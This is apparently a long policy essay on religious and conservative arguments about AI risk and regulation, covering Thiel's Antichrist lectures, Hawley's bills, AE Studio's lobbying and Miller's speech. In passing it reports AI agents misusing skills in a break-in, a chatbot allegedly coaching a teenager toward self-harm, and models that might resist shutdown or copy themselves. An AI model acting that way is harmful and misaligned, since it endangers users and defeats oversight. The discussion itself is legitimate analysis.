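A trustee may sometimes be allowed to gamble. In Jesus's parable of the talents, a master praises two servants who traded with the money he left them and punishes a third who buried his share out of fear. A Christian who sees invention as a task from God could say that halting AI repeats the third servant's mistake. Thiel made a related case in a 2015 essay quoted in Public Intellectuals Project's *Godly Capitalism and The Movement to Order*. He wrote that people can and will master chaos and nature, and traced this movement from chaos to order back to Genesis.

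But the servants in the parable risked only money that their master had given them. An AI company that risks everyone's lives is risking what God entrusted to other people, without their consent. A duty to bring order out of chaos is also a poor reason to build a machine that nobody can control.

The ban on gambling still needs a limit, because almost any new technology has some tiny chance of ending in disaster. In *Existential risks from a Thomist Christian perspective*, the philosopher Riedener (2021) offers a workable one. He starts from Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian who held that people may sometimes cause a harm they foresee but don't intend. Whether the harm is permissible depends on how bad it is, how good the intended result is, and whether they could get that result without the harm. Riedener compares humanity's present course to speeding over a pedestrian crossing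 to be on time for a faculty meeting. The driver means no harm, but he could slow down and lose almost nothing.

On this view, a trustee may not take a serious risk with the whole trust when a safer course would bring most of the same good. Riedener thinks safety research and similar measures would sacrifice few of technology's promised benefits, which is probably true of research. A long halt is harder to justify this way, because patients would wait longer for drugs that AI might help discover, and some would die.

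Whether AI is a gamble on that scale is a factual question that scripture can't settle. Wells, writing for the British Christian charity CARE, cites OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who said in 2023 that the bad case was "lights out for all of us". Robert Maginnis is more doubtful. In The Christian Post's *AI is arriving at the most dangerous possible moment* (2026), he suggests that the greatest near-term danger may be AI speeding up a conflict between nuclear powers, leaving leaders only minutes to decide, rather than machines turning on humanity. A steward should fear nuclear war just as much, but would need different measures to prevent it. Maginnis describes proposals to protect nuclear command systems from AI and to set up a hotline for AI crises, and governments could adopt both without holding back any new models.

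A more basic problem with applying stewardship to AI is that churchgoers know the idea mostly from appeals to conserve things God made, such as the climate and wildlife. Companies make AI, and nobody has a duty to conserve it. In Transformer's *How the Catholic Church thinks about superintelligence*, the papal adviser Paolo Benanti applies stewardship where it fits most easily, to the energy, water and minerals that AI consumes. His point could justify refusing a data centre in a dry region, but it doesn't address the risk of losing control of AI, since an uncontrollable system could run on solar power.

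The stewardship argument covers loss of control only if it is about protecting people and the rest of creation from AI. A writer in The Anglican, a Canadian church newspaper, describes the duty by saying, "We are responsible for what we build." This version of the argument applies to extinction and other vast disasters as well as to pollution. It helps little with fake sexual images or lost jobs, which do serious harm without threatening all of creation.

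### The image of God

The argument from human dignity starts from the individual person:

1. Human beings have a special worth because God made them in his image.
2. People who respect that worth will not let a machine replace human judgement or love where these matter most.
3. Some AI systems do replace them.
4. So nobody should build or use AI in that way.

Christians disagree about what the image of God consists of. Aquinas located it in the intellect, which posed little threat to human worth when no machine could reason. But if intelligence gives people their worth, a more intelligent machine might be worth more. Riedener leaves open whether the universe would become more valuable if a higher artificial intelligence replaced humanity. The article in The Anglican argues that Christians may not treat humanity as disposable even if machines become conscious. That argument works only if God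 gives the image to human beings as such, regardless of their intelligence.

Pope Leo's encyclical supports that view by stressing what AI lacks, including a body, according to IBTimes UK's *Peter Thiel Warns AI Could 'Summon the Antichrist'*.

The claim about human judgement is also hard to apply, because people already rely on machines for many decisions, and few Christians object to an autopilot. The Western Journal's *Christians Must Show Why AI Code Can Never Replace God's Creation*, a commentary from the Family Research Council's news outlet, sets the limit at the point where AI stops being a tool and becomes an authority, which happens when people ask it the questions about identity and purpose that they once took to God, their parents and their community. This test is sensible for chatbots, but a judge or an army officer would need a different one, because a program can decide a prison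 sentence or choose a target without discussing identity or purpose.

The argument from dignity is easy to make against companion chatbots, and a Christian can make it without predicting how AI will develop. A company that sells a teenager a simulated friend offers the appearance of love from something that cannot love, and it may earn more the longer the teenager keeps using it.

A believer can be certain that an AI has no soul and still not know whether it will obey, so a religious argument about loss of control needs a further step. One possible step is in Genesis 1:26, which links being made in God's image to having authority over the earth. People who let a machine take over that authority would be giving up part of what being made in God's image involves. Riedener draws on Aquinas, who thought that human beings are the only creatures with bodies that can know God, to argue that human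 extinction would leave nothing on earth made in his image. Both arguments work only with evidence that an AI system could escape control, which theology can't provide.

### Idolatry and Babel

The third argument is about the attitude of the people who build AI and of those who put their hopes in it:

1. It is a sin to give a created thing the trust that belongs to God, or to grasp at powers that belong to him.
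2. People who build superintelligence are grasping at such powers, and others hope that it will save them.
3. So Christians should oppose building it.

One biblical basis for this is the story of Babel in Genesis 11, which Pope Leo also uses in his encyclical. The Western Journal's commentary relies on Romans 1:25, where Paul condemns people who exchanged the truth about God for a lie and worshipped created things.

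Some evidence suggests that people in technology think this way. Willour quotes the venture capitalist Bryan Johnson as saying "we are building God in the form of superintelligence", and Patheos' *AI and Public Theology* notes that some people hope for "technological salvation". But Johnson is best known for his efforts to avoid death, and he doesn't run a leading AI laboratory. Many engineers would say they are trying to write a better program. If the sin lies in wanting to make a god, the argument doesn't apply to a team with modest aims whose system escapes by accident.

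Riedener's account of pride covers that case. For Aquinas, proud people aim higher than is proportionate to them. Riedener argues that if humanity died out through a technology it could not control, that would show it had overestimated its mastery, whatever its engineers believed about God. On this account, pride includes carelessness about one's own limits, and a company can check for it by asking whether it can stop what it has built.

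Some Christian objections to new technology have been mistaken. In 1722 the English clergyman Edmund Massey preached that smallpox inoculation usurped God's authority, but inoculation later saved many lives. Anyone who compares superintelligence to the Tower of Babel therefore has to explain how it differs from a medicine. The most plausible difference is that doctors could stop inoculating if too many patients died, whereas people might not be able to stop a superintelligence.

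The argument about idolatry is the only one of the four that deals directly with the threat to faith, including the danger that people will treat a chatbot's answers as revelation. It doesn't cover most everyday harms, such as apps that make fake nude images from people's photographs or employers replacing clerks with software, because these need not involve worship or pride.

### Protecting the weak

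The last argument is the one politicians use most readily:

1. God requires the strong to protect people who cannot protect themselves.
2. AI does much of its harm to such people.
3. Companies and governments could prevent much of that harm.
4. So they must.

Few Christians or Jews would dispute the duty to protect vulnerable people. In Exodus 22 God forbids Israel to mistreat widows and orphans, and in Matthew 25 Jesus counts what people do for "the least of these" as done for him. Within days of his election, Pope Leo suggested that working-class people were at particular risk from AI (RealClearReligion, 2025). Benanti asks that AI narrow inequality instead of widening it.

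Who counts as weak depends on the harm. Children plainly do, while office workers who may lose their jobs are vulnerable but not the poorest. AI can also help the weak. Willour describes inventors who use it to fight human trafficking and protect children from online predators. A general slowdown might delay their work, so concern for the weak is a better basis for rules on particular products than for a halt.

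Concern for the weak applies to loss of control over AI only indirectly. An AI that nobody could stop would endanger everyone, but the weak would have the fewest ways to cope. A patient on a ventilator, for example, couldn't walk out of a hospital whose computers had failed.

Effective altruists often appeal to the enormous number of people not yet born, who can't protect themselves. Riedener doubts that Christian charity supports this appeal, because he thinks charity is more about making people happy than about bringing more happy people into existence. He relies instead on the duty not to do harm, which he considers stricter than charity. Aquinas let people show more charity to those close to them, but killing someone is presumably just as wrong if the victim dies in a thousand years as in one. Good works elsewhere can't cancel the duty either. By this reasoning, an AI company could not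 make up for a reckless release by paying for a children's hospital.

### If God will not let humanity perish

Someone who accepts all four arguments may still feel no urgency, believing that an all-powerful God who loves humanity will not let it die out and that the matter can be left to him. The 2009 survey that Torres cites, in which Christians overwhelmingly did not expect human extinction, suggests that many hold at least part of this view.

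The Bible offers less reassurance about human extinction than believers might expect. In Genesis 9:11 God promises that a flood will never again destroy all life, but he doesn't mention other causes. Riedener points to Revelation 20, where the nations gather for battle shortly before the earth and the heavens disappear. He concludes that, if anything, the Bible makes extinction by human action "a very live option". Premier Christianity, a British magazine, raises the possibility that God would let humanity use its freedom to destroy itself and then start again from nothing.

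Even a Christian who is sure that humanity will survive has reason to worry about AI. The Black Death killed perhaps a third or more of Europe's people, and tens of millions died in the Second World War. If God has promised that humanity will survive, that promise did not rule out those disasters, and it does not rule out AI killing a billion people.

Christians also don't treat providence as a reason to be careless in ordinary life. Riedener observes that they believe God governs what happens on the roads but still stop at red lights and check their brakes. He mentions a suggestion by Dominic Roser, another contributor to the debate, that faith allows people to give up some control. Riedener finds that position unstable because he can't see why God's care would justify being a little careless but not completely so. Roser may still be right about how people feel, since a believer can take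 every precaution and worry less about the outcome.

In Matthew 4, the devil takes Jesus to the top of the temple and tells him to jump, since angels will catch him. Jesus doesn't deny that they would, but answers that people must not put God to the test. Similarly, a developer who released a system that might be uncontrollable, trusting God to prevent the worst, would be putting God to the test and endangering everyone else too.

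Belief in God limits what people may do to prevent a catastrophe. Some utilitarians might accept killing an innocent scientist if it made extinction less likely. In Riedener's account, Christians may not kill, steal or lie for that purpose, but they can still do research, campaign and press for laws.

### Thiel's lectures on the Antichrist

Thiel has made the most elaborate religious case against caution. He co-founded PayPal and Palantir, whose software governments use for surveillance, and he calls himself a "small-o orthodox Christian". In Christian tradition the Antichrist is the figure who deceives the world before its end. Tuddenham (2026), in *Peter Thiel says Obama and Pope Leo are exploiting AI fears*, describes a lecture tour on the subject that began in San Francisco in 2025 and went on to Paris, Rome and Nashville. The talks were mostly private, but reporters obtained recordings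 of some. Put as premises, his case is roughly this:

1. People who fear a catastrophe from AI will want a government with power over the whole world to prevent it.
2. Nobody could escape such a government.
3. The Bible foretells that the Antichrist will take power by promising peace and safety.
4. So Christians should resist those who want to regulate AI in the name of safety.

Thiel objects to the remedy proposed for AI risk, though he doesn't say that AI is harmless. Joe Lonsdale, who co-founded Palantir with Thiel and writes as an admirer, quotes him in *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist* as saying that people's "default political solution" to existential risks is "one-world governance".

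Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025) gives the most detail on the San Francisco talks. Thiel said that a twenty-first-century Antichrist would be a Luddite who wants to stop all science. He called Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, two early writers on the danger of superintelligence, "legionnaires of the Antichrist", along with the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg. He argued that global power is hard to escape, citing the tax treaties, sanctions and financial surveillance that make it difficult to hide money. In Nashville he accused Pope Leo of taking up AI to distract people from the church's child abuse scandals.

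Much of Thiel's argument depends on 1 Thessalonians 5:3, which gives him little support. Arc Magazine objects that he misreads the passage. Paul writes that while people are saying "peace and safety", sudden destruction will come on them. He doesn't mention the Antichrist there or treat the words as a tyrant's slogan. The people in the verse think they are safe, whereas Yudkowsky and Bostrom have spent years arguing that nobody is. Paul's warning applies more naturally to a company that calls an untested system safe.

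Elsewhere in the New Testament, the signs of the Antichrist are religious. Seen & Unseen, a British Christian magazine, quotes 1 John, where the spirit of the Antichrist refuses to acknowledge Jesus, and 2 Thessalonians, where Paul's "man of lawlessness" proclaims himself to be God. Neither description fits an official who inspects AI models, and the second sounds more like people who talk of building a god.

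Thiel also cites a story from 1900 by the Russian philosopher Vladimir Solovyov, in which the Antichrist is a popular humanitarian who brings peace. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, recalls that at the end of the story an elder asks the Antichrist what he believes about Christ, and he cannot answer. His silence about Christ, rather than a desire for peace or regulation, reveals who he is.

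Another dispute concerns the *katechon*, the "restrainer" in 2 Thessalonians 2 who holds back the lawless one. Thiel thinks the United States is the natural candidate for this role, though he admits that it could also become the Antichrist's power base. According to Farrow's *Corrupting the Katechon*, the Austrian theologian Wolfgang Palaver introduced Thiel decades ago to the work of Carl Schmitt, the German jurist who made the idea famous. Palaver's *Desacralize the Katechon, Do Not Create Empires!* (2025) answers Thiel's earlier talks, as it was first published before the San Francisco lectures. Palaver argues that a restraining power is a human institution that uses some violence to prevent worse violence, and that Christians should never treat it as holy. A council led by the head of the Russian Orthodox Church treated Russia this way in 2024, when it called the country a katechon and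 the invasion of Ukraine a holy war.

Palaver adds that Paul's warning about people who promise "peace and security" applies to the restrainer, because it too offers security. He rejects the choice between rival empires and a world state. Following Pope Francis, he hopes for a unity of nations in which each gives up some sovereignty but keeps its own character.

Other critics point to Thiel's interests. Lichtenberg notes that Thiel's Antichrist looks exactly like the people who want to regulate his companies. *Is Peter Thiel the Antichrist?* (Smiley, 2026), published in Baptist News Global, turns the charge on Thiel, citing his extreme wealth, his influence and his tools that help governments watch their citizens. These are good reasons to check Thiel's reasoning closely, but he could profit from his conclusion and still be right. A stronger objection is that Christians have a long record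 of misidentifying the Antichrist. The Lamp, a Catholic magazine, recalls that they have given the title to Nero, Attila the Hun, the emperor Frederick II and the papacy.

In 2026 Thiel and Sam Wolfe argued in First Things' *The Pope and the Antichrist* that Pope Benedict XVI believed he was living in the end times. David Gibson of Fordham University thinks they misread Benedict, according to RELEVANT's *Peter Thiel Has Spent Three Years Lecturing on the Antichrist*, while VoegelinView's *Pope Benedict XVI and the End Times* defends them. No AI policy depends on who is right. Lichtenberg presents the essay as a portrait of the technology regulator, but it mentions AI only once, in a list of dangers that young people fear.

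Thiel's worry about world government is reasonable even without the Antichrist. Frightened people do hand over power, and a world government with no rival would be very hard to remove. Many who want AI regulated would agree. But most proposals to regulate AI come nowhere near a world government, and a company that controlled a superintelligence could become just as hard to escape. *Peter Thiel Accuses Pope Leo of Serving as Chinese Communist Agent* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the encyclical in which Leo described Babel as a place with "a single language, a single technology, a single direction". Leo and Thiel both fear a single power over everyone, but they disagree about whether it is more likely to come from governments or from technology companies.

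It is hard to know how many believers Thiel persuades. Gibson considers Thiel's outlook fairly standard American evangelicalism with new names attached, so listeners who grew up with prophecy charts may find it familiar. *AI, the Antichrist, and the Battle for Authority in the Digital Age* (The Washington Stand, 2026) says Thiel is wrong about some things but refuses to side with the people who protested against his lectures in Rome. Motycka, in *Thiel’s 'Antichrist' Never Turns Up*, was less impressed after about six hours of lectures in Nashville.

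### Testing before release

All four arguments for caution support a law that would require independent experts to test the most capable AI models before release and let a regulator block any that fail. But what the experts should look for differs with each argument.

| Argument | What the experts should check | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Stewardship | Whether the model could cause a vast disaster or resist being switched off | An escape during training, before the test |
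| Image of God | Whether it poses as a friend or makes decisions that need a person | How a buyer uses it afterwards |
| Idolatry and Babel | Whether the company understands and can stop what it built | The builders' ambitions |
| Protection of the weak | Whether it harms children or treats poor people unfairly | Jobs lost because the model works well |

Stewardship gives the strongest support for safety testing, because it puts the burden of proof on the developer. Aquinas held that someone who kills by accident is partly guilty if he did not take "due care", and a company that skipped an available test would have trouble claiming that it had taken due care. No test can prove that a model is perfectly safe, so the regulator would have to decide how much risk is acceptable. A steward should also want some tests during training, since a dangerous system could cause harm before its release.

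People who argue from human dignity would want experts to examine issues that an engineer might overlook. A companion chatbot could pass every test for dangerous capabilities and still tell a lonely boy that it loves him. Regulators would need a separate rule against that, and Christians would have to agree on which imitations of friendship are wrong.

Testing is least satisfying to people who think superintelligence is an idol, because a system that passes is still an idol to them, and passing might only make its builders prouder. They would prefer a prohibition but might accept testing as the most that a legislature will enact. Christians who understand pride as overconfidence can accept testing more easily, because a test run by outsiders is a good way to correct overconfidence.

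How well testing protects the weak depends largely on which people the experts have in mind. A model that is safe for an adult programmer may be dangerous for a twelve-year-old. Testing can't do much about unemployment, because the better a model performs, the more jobs it may replace. Workers would need retraining, income support or a say in how employers use AI.

Trusting in providence gives a believer no reason to oppose the tests, just as praying gives a driver no reason to oppose brake inspections. Thiel's worry about world government applies only if enforcing the tests would require one. A single country could require tests for every AI model sold within its borders, and others could choose to accept the results, as many countries already do with each other's aircraft safety certificates.

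## Conservative arguments for and against AI safeguards

Conservatives who want AI safeguards usually cite children and the family, the dignity of work, concentrated power, national security or prudence. Many of them are religious, but an atheist could accept most of their reasoning. Conservatives who oppose safeguards argue that regulation protects large companies, invites censorship, burdens business and helps China.

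### Children and the family

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, makes the argument about children most plainly. In *AI Will Control Us If We Do Not Control It* (2026), he called a child's bedroom the "most dangerous frontier" of AI and told the story of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who started using ChatGPT for homework and came to confide in it. Adam's parents allege that the chatbot discouraged him from telling them he was struggling and coached him in how to end his life. Hawley's GUARD Act, which a Senate committee passed unanimously, would impose criminal penalties on companies whose products solicit children sexually or coach them towards self-harm. He has also suggested checking chatbot users' ages, on the grounds that children may not drive or drink either, according to his Senate office's *Senator Hawley Warns ‘AI Threatens the Working Man’ at NatCon5* (2025).

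Almost every conservative already accepts that the law may keep dangerous things away from children. But an argument for AI safeguards based on this principle can easily end up covering only chatbots for minors.

Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies takes the family argument further, describing Silicon Valley and the family as "rival claimants to the future" in an essay for Compact, a magazine of the populist right. He wants a working group from several federal agencies to study how technology affects families and advise the president. The group would cover much more than chatbots, but it would have no power to stop a company from releasing a product.

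### Work

Hawley's argument about work comes from the Puritans, who thought of a person's job as a calling. He thinks work supports a family and makes a person independent, so a universal basic income would deepen an unemployed man's problem by paying him to do nothing. At the 2025 National Conservatism Conference, an annual meeting of the nationalist right, he proposed reserving most jobs for humans. He said only humans should drive trucks, enter into contracts or advise on critical medical treatment, according to The Daily Signal's *Hawley Decries Transhumanism as Elitists’ Contempt for Common People*. The Trichordist's *Senator Josh @HawleyMO Throws Down on Big Tech’s Copyright Theft* (2025) records that he also wanted companies to report each time they replace a worker with a machine.

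The reporting rule is modest and would give legislators figures they lack. Reserving jobs for humans is a far bigger step. If self-driving trucks turned out to crash less often than human drivers, banning them to protect jobs would lead to more deaths.

Toscano prefers bargaining to a ban. He is particularly worried about trucking because his institute found higher marriage rates among truckers than among workers in comparable blue-collar jobs. Men who already want a family may be more likely to choose trucking, so the job might not cause the marriages. But losing a decent wage makes it harder to start a family. Toscano would have managers, truckers and unions negotiate retraining, safety standards and contracts that keep human drivers in most of the work.

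### Concentrated power

Hawley says a country governed by experts is not a republic, and he expects AI companies to set everyone else's rules unless Congress acts. In a June 2026 speech he warned that AI, left to itself, would "gather power into the fewest hands the world has ever seen". He told Republicans to choose between the party of the boardroom and the party of the worker, the family and the small town, according to his office's *Hawley Keynotes American Compass New World Gala* (2026).

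Conservatives who distrust large companies often distrust federal agencies as well, which makes lawsuits attractive to them. *Hawley Announces Guiding Principles for Future AI Legislation*, from Senator Hawley's office, lists five principles, the first of which is that citizens should be able to sue companies for harm their AI models do. At the 2025 conference, Hawley added property rights in personal data and the repeal of Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. Judges and juries in many places would then hold companies to account, and no single regulator would gain much power.

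In WORLD's *The right's looming war over AI*, Brad Littlejohn of American Compass, a think tank close to the populist right, argues that a conservative can oppose a company's business model or its executives' ideology without opposing the technology itself. For example, someone who objects to chatbots designed to keep teenagers talking can consistently welcome AI that reads X-rays. The distinction is less useful for the risk of losing control of AI, which doesn't depend on a company's motives.

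### National security

The security argument can support opposite policies. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, told a House committee on China in June 2025 that America is in two races (Beall, 2025). One is the competition for commercial and military advantage, which he wants America to win through "deregulation and acceleration". The other is the race to superintelligence, which he thinks no country can win. For the second race, he suggested narrow talks with Beijing and perhaps a treaty, if each side could verify that the other was keeping to it.

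Beall's position is coherent only if governments can tell the two races apart. Both use the same chips, data centres and engineers, and a company that builds better commercial models may be getting closer to superintelligence whether or not it intends to. Beall did not say at what point acceleration should give way to restraint.

The historian Niall Ferguson is less hopeful about talks. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026), he describes two barely controlled races, one between a handful of companies and one between two superpowers, with little sign of an arms control agreement. He thinks only money and physical limits now slow either race.

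So far, the security argument has built the most support for export controls on advanced chips. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that members of both parties pushed for tighter controls after a scandal involving the head of the chipmaker Nvidia. These controls slow Chinese companies without limiting how fast American companies can develop AI.

### Prudence

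Prudence is the old conservative rule that people should not risk things they could never rebuild. It clearly counts against an AI system that nobody could switch off. Dean Ball, the lead author of the White House's AI Action Plan, does not oppose AI, but Littlejohn quotes him telling the 2025 conference that the bright future he hopes for is "fragile" and that a tiny error could send the country badly wrong. National Affairs, a conservative policy journal, made a related complaint about social media, accusing the platforms of valuing speed, growth and innovation above everything else.

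Prudence is also a reason to be wary of sweeping new laws, because federal agencies are hard to abolish and conservatives have heard many predictions of disaster that did not come true. City Journal's *The Techlash is Silly. We Still Have to Address It* (2026), from the free-market Manhattan Institute, dismisses predictions of catastrophe and argues that they hold back important technology. People who defend AI safeguards as prudent therefore have to show that an irreversible disaster is a serious possibility, though not that it is likely.

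Another essay in Compact avoids the argument over predictions by judging generative AI on what it has already done. It argues that the technology's spread will make people less free and less virtuous and degrade their culture. It proposes limiting human-like AI that competes with authors and artists. Readers who think talk of extinction is absurd could still agree with all of this.

### AE Studio's pitch to Republicans

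AE Studio, the alignment research company, combined several of these themes in the case it took to Republican lawmakers in 2024. *Making a conservative case for alignment* makes these main arguments:

- Keeping AI from disempowering humanity is conservative in the most basic sense, because it preserves what earlier generations built.
- Conservatives should be willing to think through terrible possibilities, as the strategist Herman Kahn did with nuclear war.
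- To beat China, America has to lead in safety as well as capability.
- Republicans are less likely than Democrats to load a technical programme with unrelated social goals.
- Alignment research can make AI systems more capable, so safety and innovation can advance together.

The company's staff met members of the House task force on AI, senior congressional aides and think tank researchers. They first explained how little anyone understands about how AI models work internally and how predictably models improve with scale, then described security holes at AI laboratories and Chinese theft of American technology. They held back their own proposals until their listeners understood this. The staff said the politicians then began suggesting remedies themselves, such as more money for the government's AI Safety Institute. When lawmakers asked how to solve alignment, the company proposed a public-private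 research effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

The claim about capability is the weakest part of the pitch. An "alignment tax" is the money or performance a developer gives up to align a system. AE Studio expected Republicans to reject any large alignment tax, so it hoped for a negative one, meaning alignment methods that also make a system more capable. Some methods already do this. For example, a chatbot that follows instructions closely is safer and more useful than one that ignores them.

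A critic commenting on the post explained why the benefit may not last. Training today's models to behave well partly means making them able to do what people want. A much more capable system would already have that ability, and the question would be whether it behaved that way. The critic saw no reason to expect that making such a system trustworthy would also make it more capable. The Hugging Face break-in later supported this distinction between ability and behavior, since OpenAI's agents had plenty of skill and misused it.

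The critic also thought it harmful to tell lawmakers that nobody needs to slow down, because slower progress and serious regulation will probably be necessary. A senator who voted for research on the understanding that safety requires no slowdown would have some reason to feel misled when the same people later ask for limits. Another commenter feared that a Manhattan Project for safety could become one for more powerful AI if the wrong person ran it.

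One commenter, closer to AE Studio's intended audience, was a centrist who had been voting for conservatives and thought predictions of AI doom far-fetched. The commenter said that "alignment" sounded like aligning AI with the left-wing companies that make it, and recommended presenting it as getting AI to do what its user asks. Conservatives would probably like that better, but it changes the policy, because an AI that did whatever its user asked would also help a user attack a power station.

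Another commenter pointed out that the post never mentions Christianity and asked how many ordinary conservatives the company had talked to. The company replied that it was trying to persuade policymakers and thinkers in Washington, who are not typical conservatives. Lobbying does target such people, but meetings with them don't show whether the pitch would work in a church. Lawmakers also have to explain their votes to constituents, many of whom are Christians.

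Some readers objected to making a conservative case at all, because they thought any mention of party could turn AI safety into a partisan fight. AE Studio replied that the fight had already begun, with progressives attaching other causes to AI safety and people on the right starting to dismiss the whole subject as "woke".

### Geoffrey Miller's call for stigma

Geoffrey Miller, a psychologist at the University of New Mexico, asked for much more than research money in his speech to the 2025 National Conservatism Conference, published as *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference last week* (2025). Miller puts the chance that superintelligence would wipe out humanity well above 50%, but he had noticed that audiences found extinction too remote to worry about. So he spent most of the talk on what superintelligence would ruin even if everyone survived.

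Miller warned that AI tutors would teach children the values of the companies that trained the AI, and that machines would take every job, leaving families permanently dependent on welfare. He also warned that young people would lose interest in marrying each other because artificial companions would be so attractive, and that technologists would worship a "sand-god", named after the silicon in computer chips. Miller compared AI systems to immigrants who take jobs and never assimilate. The comparison suited that audience, but it would put off others who might oppose superintelligence, such as Catholic bishops who defend immigrants.

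Miller wants strict laws and treaties to end the development of superintelligence worldwide. He doesn't object to all AI, and advises a company that uses it for matchmaking. He also wants people to treat anyone building superintelligence as a traitor to their country and their faith. Stigma can work where laws don't apply, for instance by making engineers ashamed to take such a job.

Miller's answer on China uses game theory. In an ordinary arms race, each country is safer with the weapon than without it, whatever its rival does, so both build it. He argues that superintelligence is different because it would destroy whoever built it. Once both governments understood this, neither would want to build it even in secret, and stopping would be easy. But a government that thought its own engineers could control the system would still have a reason to build it first, which is why Beall's insistence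 on verification matters.

Miller judged the talk a success, citing good questions, interest from conservative media and an interview with Joe Allen. One online reader, who doubted that AI would cause extinction, was glad Miller had given the talk but challenged his claim that people grow more pessimistic the more they know about AI. The reader argued that many experts work at AI companies and evidently don't expect their work to kill them.

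Kaj Sotala, a writer on the forum LessWrong, had expected to like Miller's talk but objected that Miller had demonised possible allies by including "Rationalists", the community around that forum, among the enemies of religion. Sotala argued that conservatives who believed Miller would discount the people who had worked hardest on AI safety. Miller replied that stigma was his side's main power, that technical safety work would not slow anyone down, and that companies often used such work to look responsible.

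Sotala's objection is stronger, because Miller's warning about extinction depends on technical claims about AI systems, and much of the research behind those claims comes from the people he told his audience to shun. Miller may still be right that AI companies benefit from the reputation of their safety teams.

Another reader asked whether Miller really opposed atheism and transhumanism. Miller answered that he had been an atheist for decades and now considered himself agnostic, and that he supported some reproductive technology but not replacing humanity with machines. His fear of superintelligence was evidently sincere, but a Christian who heard him warn of a false god might have assumed that he believed in God.

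### The conservative case against regulation

*The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) summarises the tech right's view that AI will bring abundance, that rules entrench the companies already on top, and that one federal law should replace the states' rules. Regulation can favour the largest companies because regulators depend on them for expertise. Those companies can help write tests that their own products pass, and new competitors then have to meet standards their rivals designed.

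This has happened in other industries, and it is a good reason to keep company staff from setting the tests. But OpenAI's president is among the main donors to the political network making this argument, which is odd, because he would have less reason to fund opponents of regulation if he thought it would protect OpenAI from competition.

Many conservatives worry more about censorship. An official who can block an AI model could refuse to approve it until it gave the answers they preferred about abortion, sex or an election, and the next administration would inherit that power. The libertarian magazine Reason criticised Hawley for worrying that AI would misinform Americans, since conservatives accuse Democrats of wanting to police misinformation. It also noted that both parties have attacked Section 230 for opposite reasons. Many Democrats want platforms to remove more posts, while many Republicans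 want them to remove fewer.

The best answer is to limit what the tests cover. Experts can check whether a model helps someone make a biological weapon, or copies itself to another computer, without judging the opinions it expresses. Congress could write those limits into the law and let companies appeal to the courts. Rules to protect children are harder to separate from speech, because a chatbot harms a child mostly through what it says.

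Regulation harms enterprise in ways that are hard to see. Nobody can name the patient who would have lived if a company had released a medical system a year earlier, or the business that never opened because its founder couldn't afford a lawyer. Toscano responds by citing the economic historian Karl Polanyi, who argued that governments created the modern market by siding with merchants against older rights, and that people naturally organised to protect what they were losing. Toscano argues that Washington has already taken the AI industry's side, so parents and workers who ask for protection are not interfering with a free market. He makes a good case that regulation is legitimate, but this doesn't settle whether a given rule does more good than harm.

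Among politicians, the most widely supported argument against safeguards is competition with China. Marc Andreessen has written that the greatest risk of AI is that China, rather than the West, will achieve global dominance, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Senator Jim Banks of Indiana expects China to "dominate us" if it wins the AI race (*Sen. Banks on AI*, Senate office, 2026). The investor Keith Rabois told a Washington forum that the country with the most successful AI would dominate the world economy (Fortune, 2026). In a Washington Times column, Lilla Nora Kiss adds the moral argument that AI from China would spread surveillance and censorship. American law can't bind Chinese laboratories, so a halt in America alone might just change who builds the most dangerous systems.

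Toscano replies that a victory can require too great a sacrifice. He quotes the economist Tyler Cowen, an AI enthusiast, who expects the next generations to struggle to live meaningful lives once they are no longer the most capable beings around. Toscano says AI is so unappealing that its supporters have to sell it as a matter of national security and ask Americans to give up their grandchildren's happiness to beat China.

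Toscano is right that winning the AI race is no use if it produces a society nobody wants. But a conservative who believes that China would impose something worse could accept that outcome and still want to race, and he doesn't show that America could slow down without falling behind. Miller and Beall do more to answer that objection, since both argue that superintelligence wouldn't benefit whoever got it first.

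Competition with China is a strong argument against an American halt but a weak one against most smaller safeguards. An age limit on companion chatbots would hardly affect the race, and Kiss herself says that America can enforce competition law and demand affordable energy without giving up the lead.

### Which safeguards each argument supports

| Argument | Age limits | Liability | Testing before release | A halt |
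|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family | Strong support | Strong support | For products children may use | Only if superintelligence itself threatens family life |
| Work | None | For use of people's work without consent | Little | For systems meant to replace most workers |
| Concentrated power | Little | Strong support | If large companies don't control the tests | If one company or state would control the result |
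| National security | Little | For careless security | Strong support | Only if China verifiably halts too |
| Prudence | Some | Little, since payment comes after the harm | Strong support | Where a failure would be permanent |

Liability is popular with conservatives because it needs no new agency, but it is poorly suited to preventing a loss of control over AI. A company that expects to pay damages for a teenager's death has a reason to prevent it. But the company could never pay for a disaster that killed millions, so the threat of a lawsuit adds little deterrence beyond the fear of bankruptcy.

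A security hawk may support testing because an untested model could leak secrets or attack American networks, but oppose the same test if it delays a release by six months while a Chinese rival catches up. Hawley has gone beyond the family argument with the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require federal testing of the most advanced systems before release. A colleague could agree with him about Adam Raine without supporting that bill.

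These differences matter more since Democrats won Congress in November 2026. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that they may get help from sceptical Republicans. They will need it in the Senate, where they hold 56 seats and usually need 60 votes to end debate on a bill. Republicans will probably be most willing to vote for protecting children from chatbots, but a bill that did only that would leave companies free to build superintelligence.

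## Whether fitting a message to people's moral values changes their minds

AE Studio and Geoffrey Miller both assumed that conservatives would take AI risk more seriously if it were described in terms of their own values. Psychologists have tested this approach, called moral reframing, for more than a decade, mostly with messages about the environment. It has changed opinions in several experiments, usually by a small amount, but there is much less evidence that it gets people to act.

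### Why the same proposal can fail or succeed

People weigh moral values differently and tend to argue from the ones that matter most to them. A listener who doesn't share those values hears no good reason to change their mind, and may decide that the proposal belongs to the other side. If an advocate ties the same proposal to a value the listener does hold, the listener can accept it without giving up their own values. For example, a law requiring tests of AI models might protect minorities from biased software and also stop a company from releasing a system that could attack the power grid. An advocate who talks only about bias may lose the vote of a senator who would have supported the law to protect the grid.

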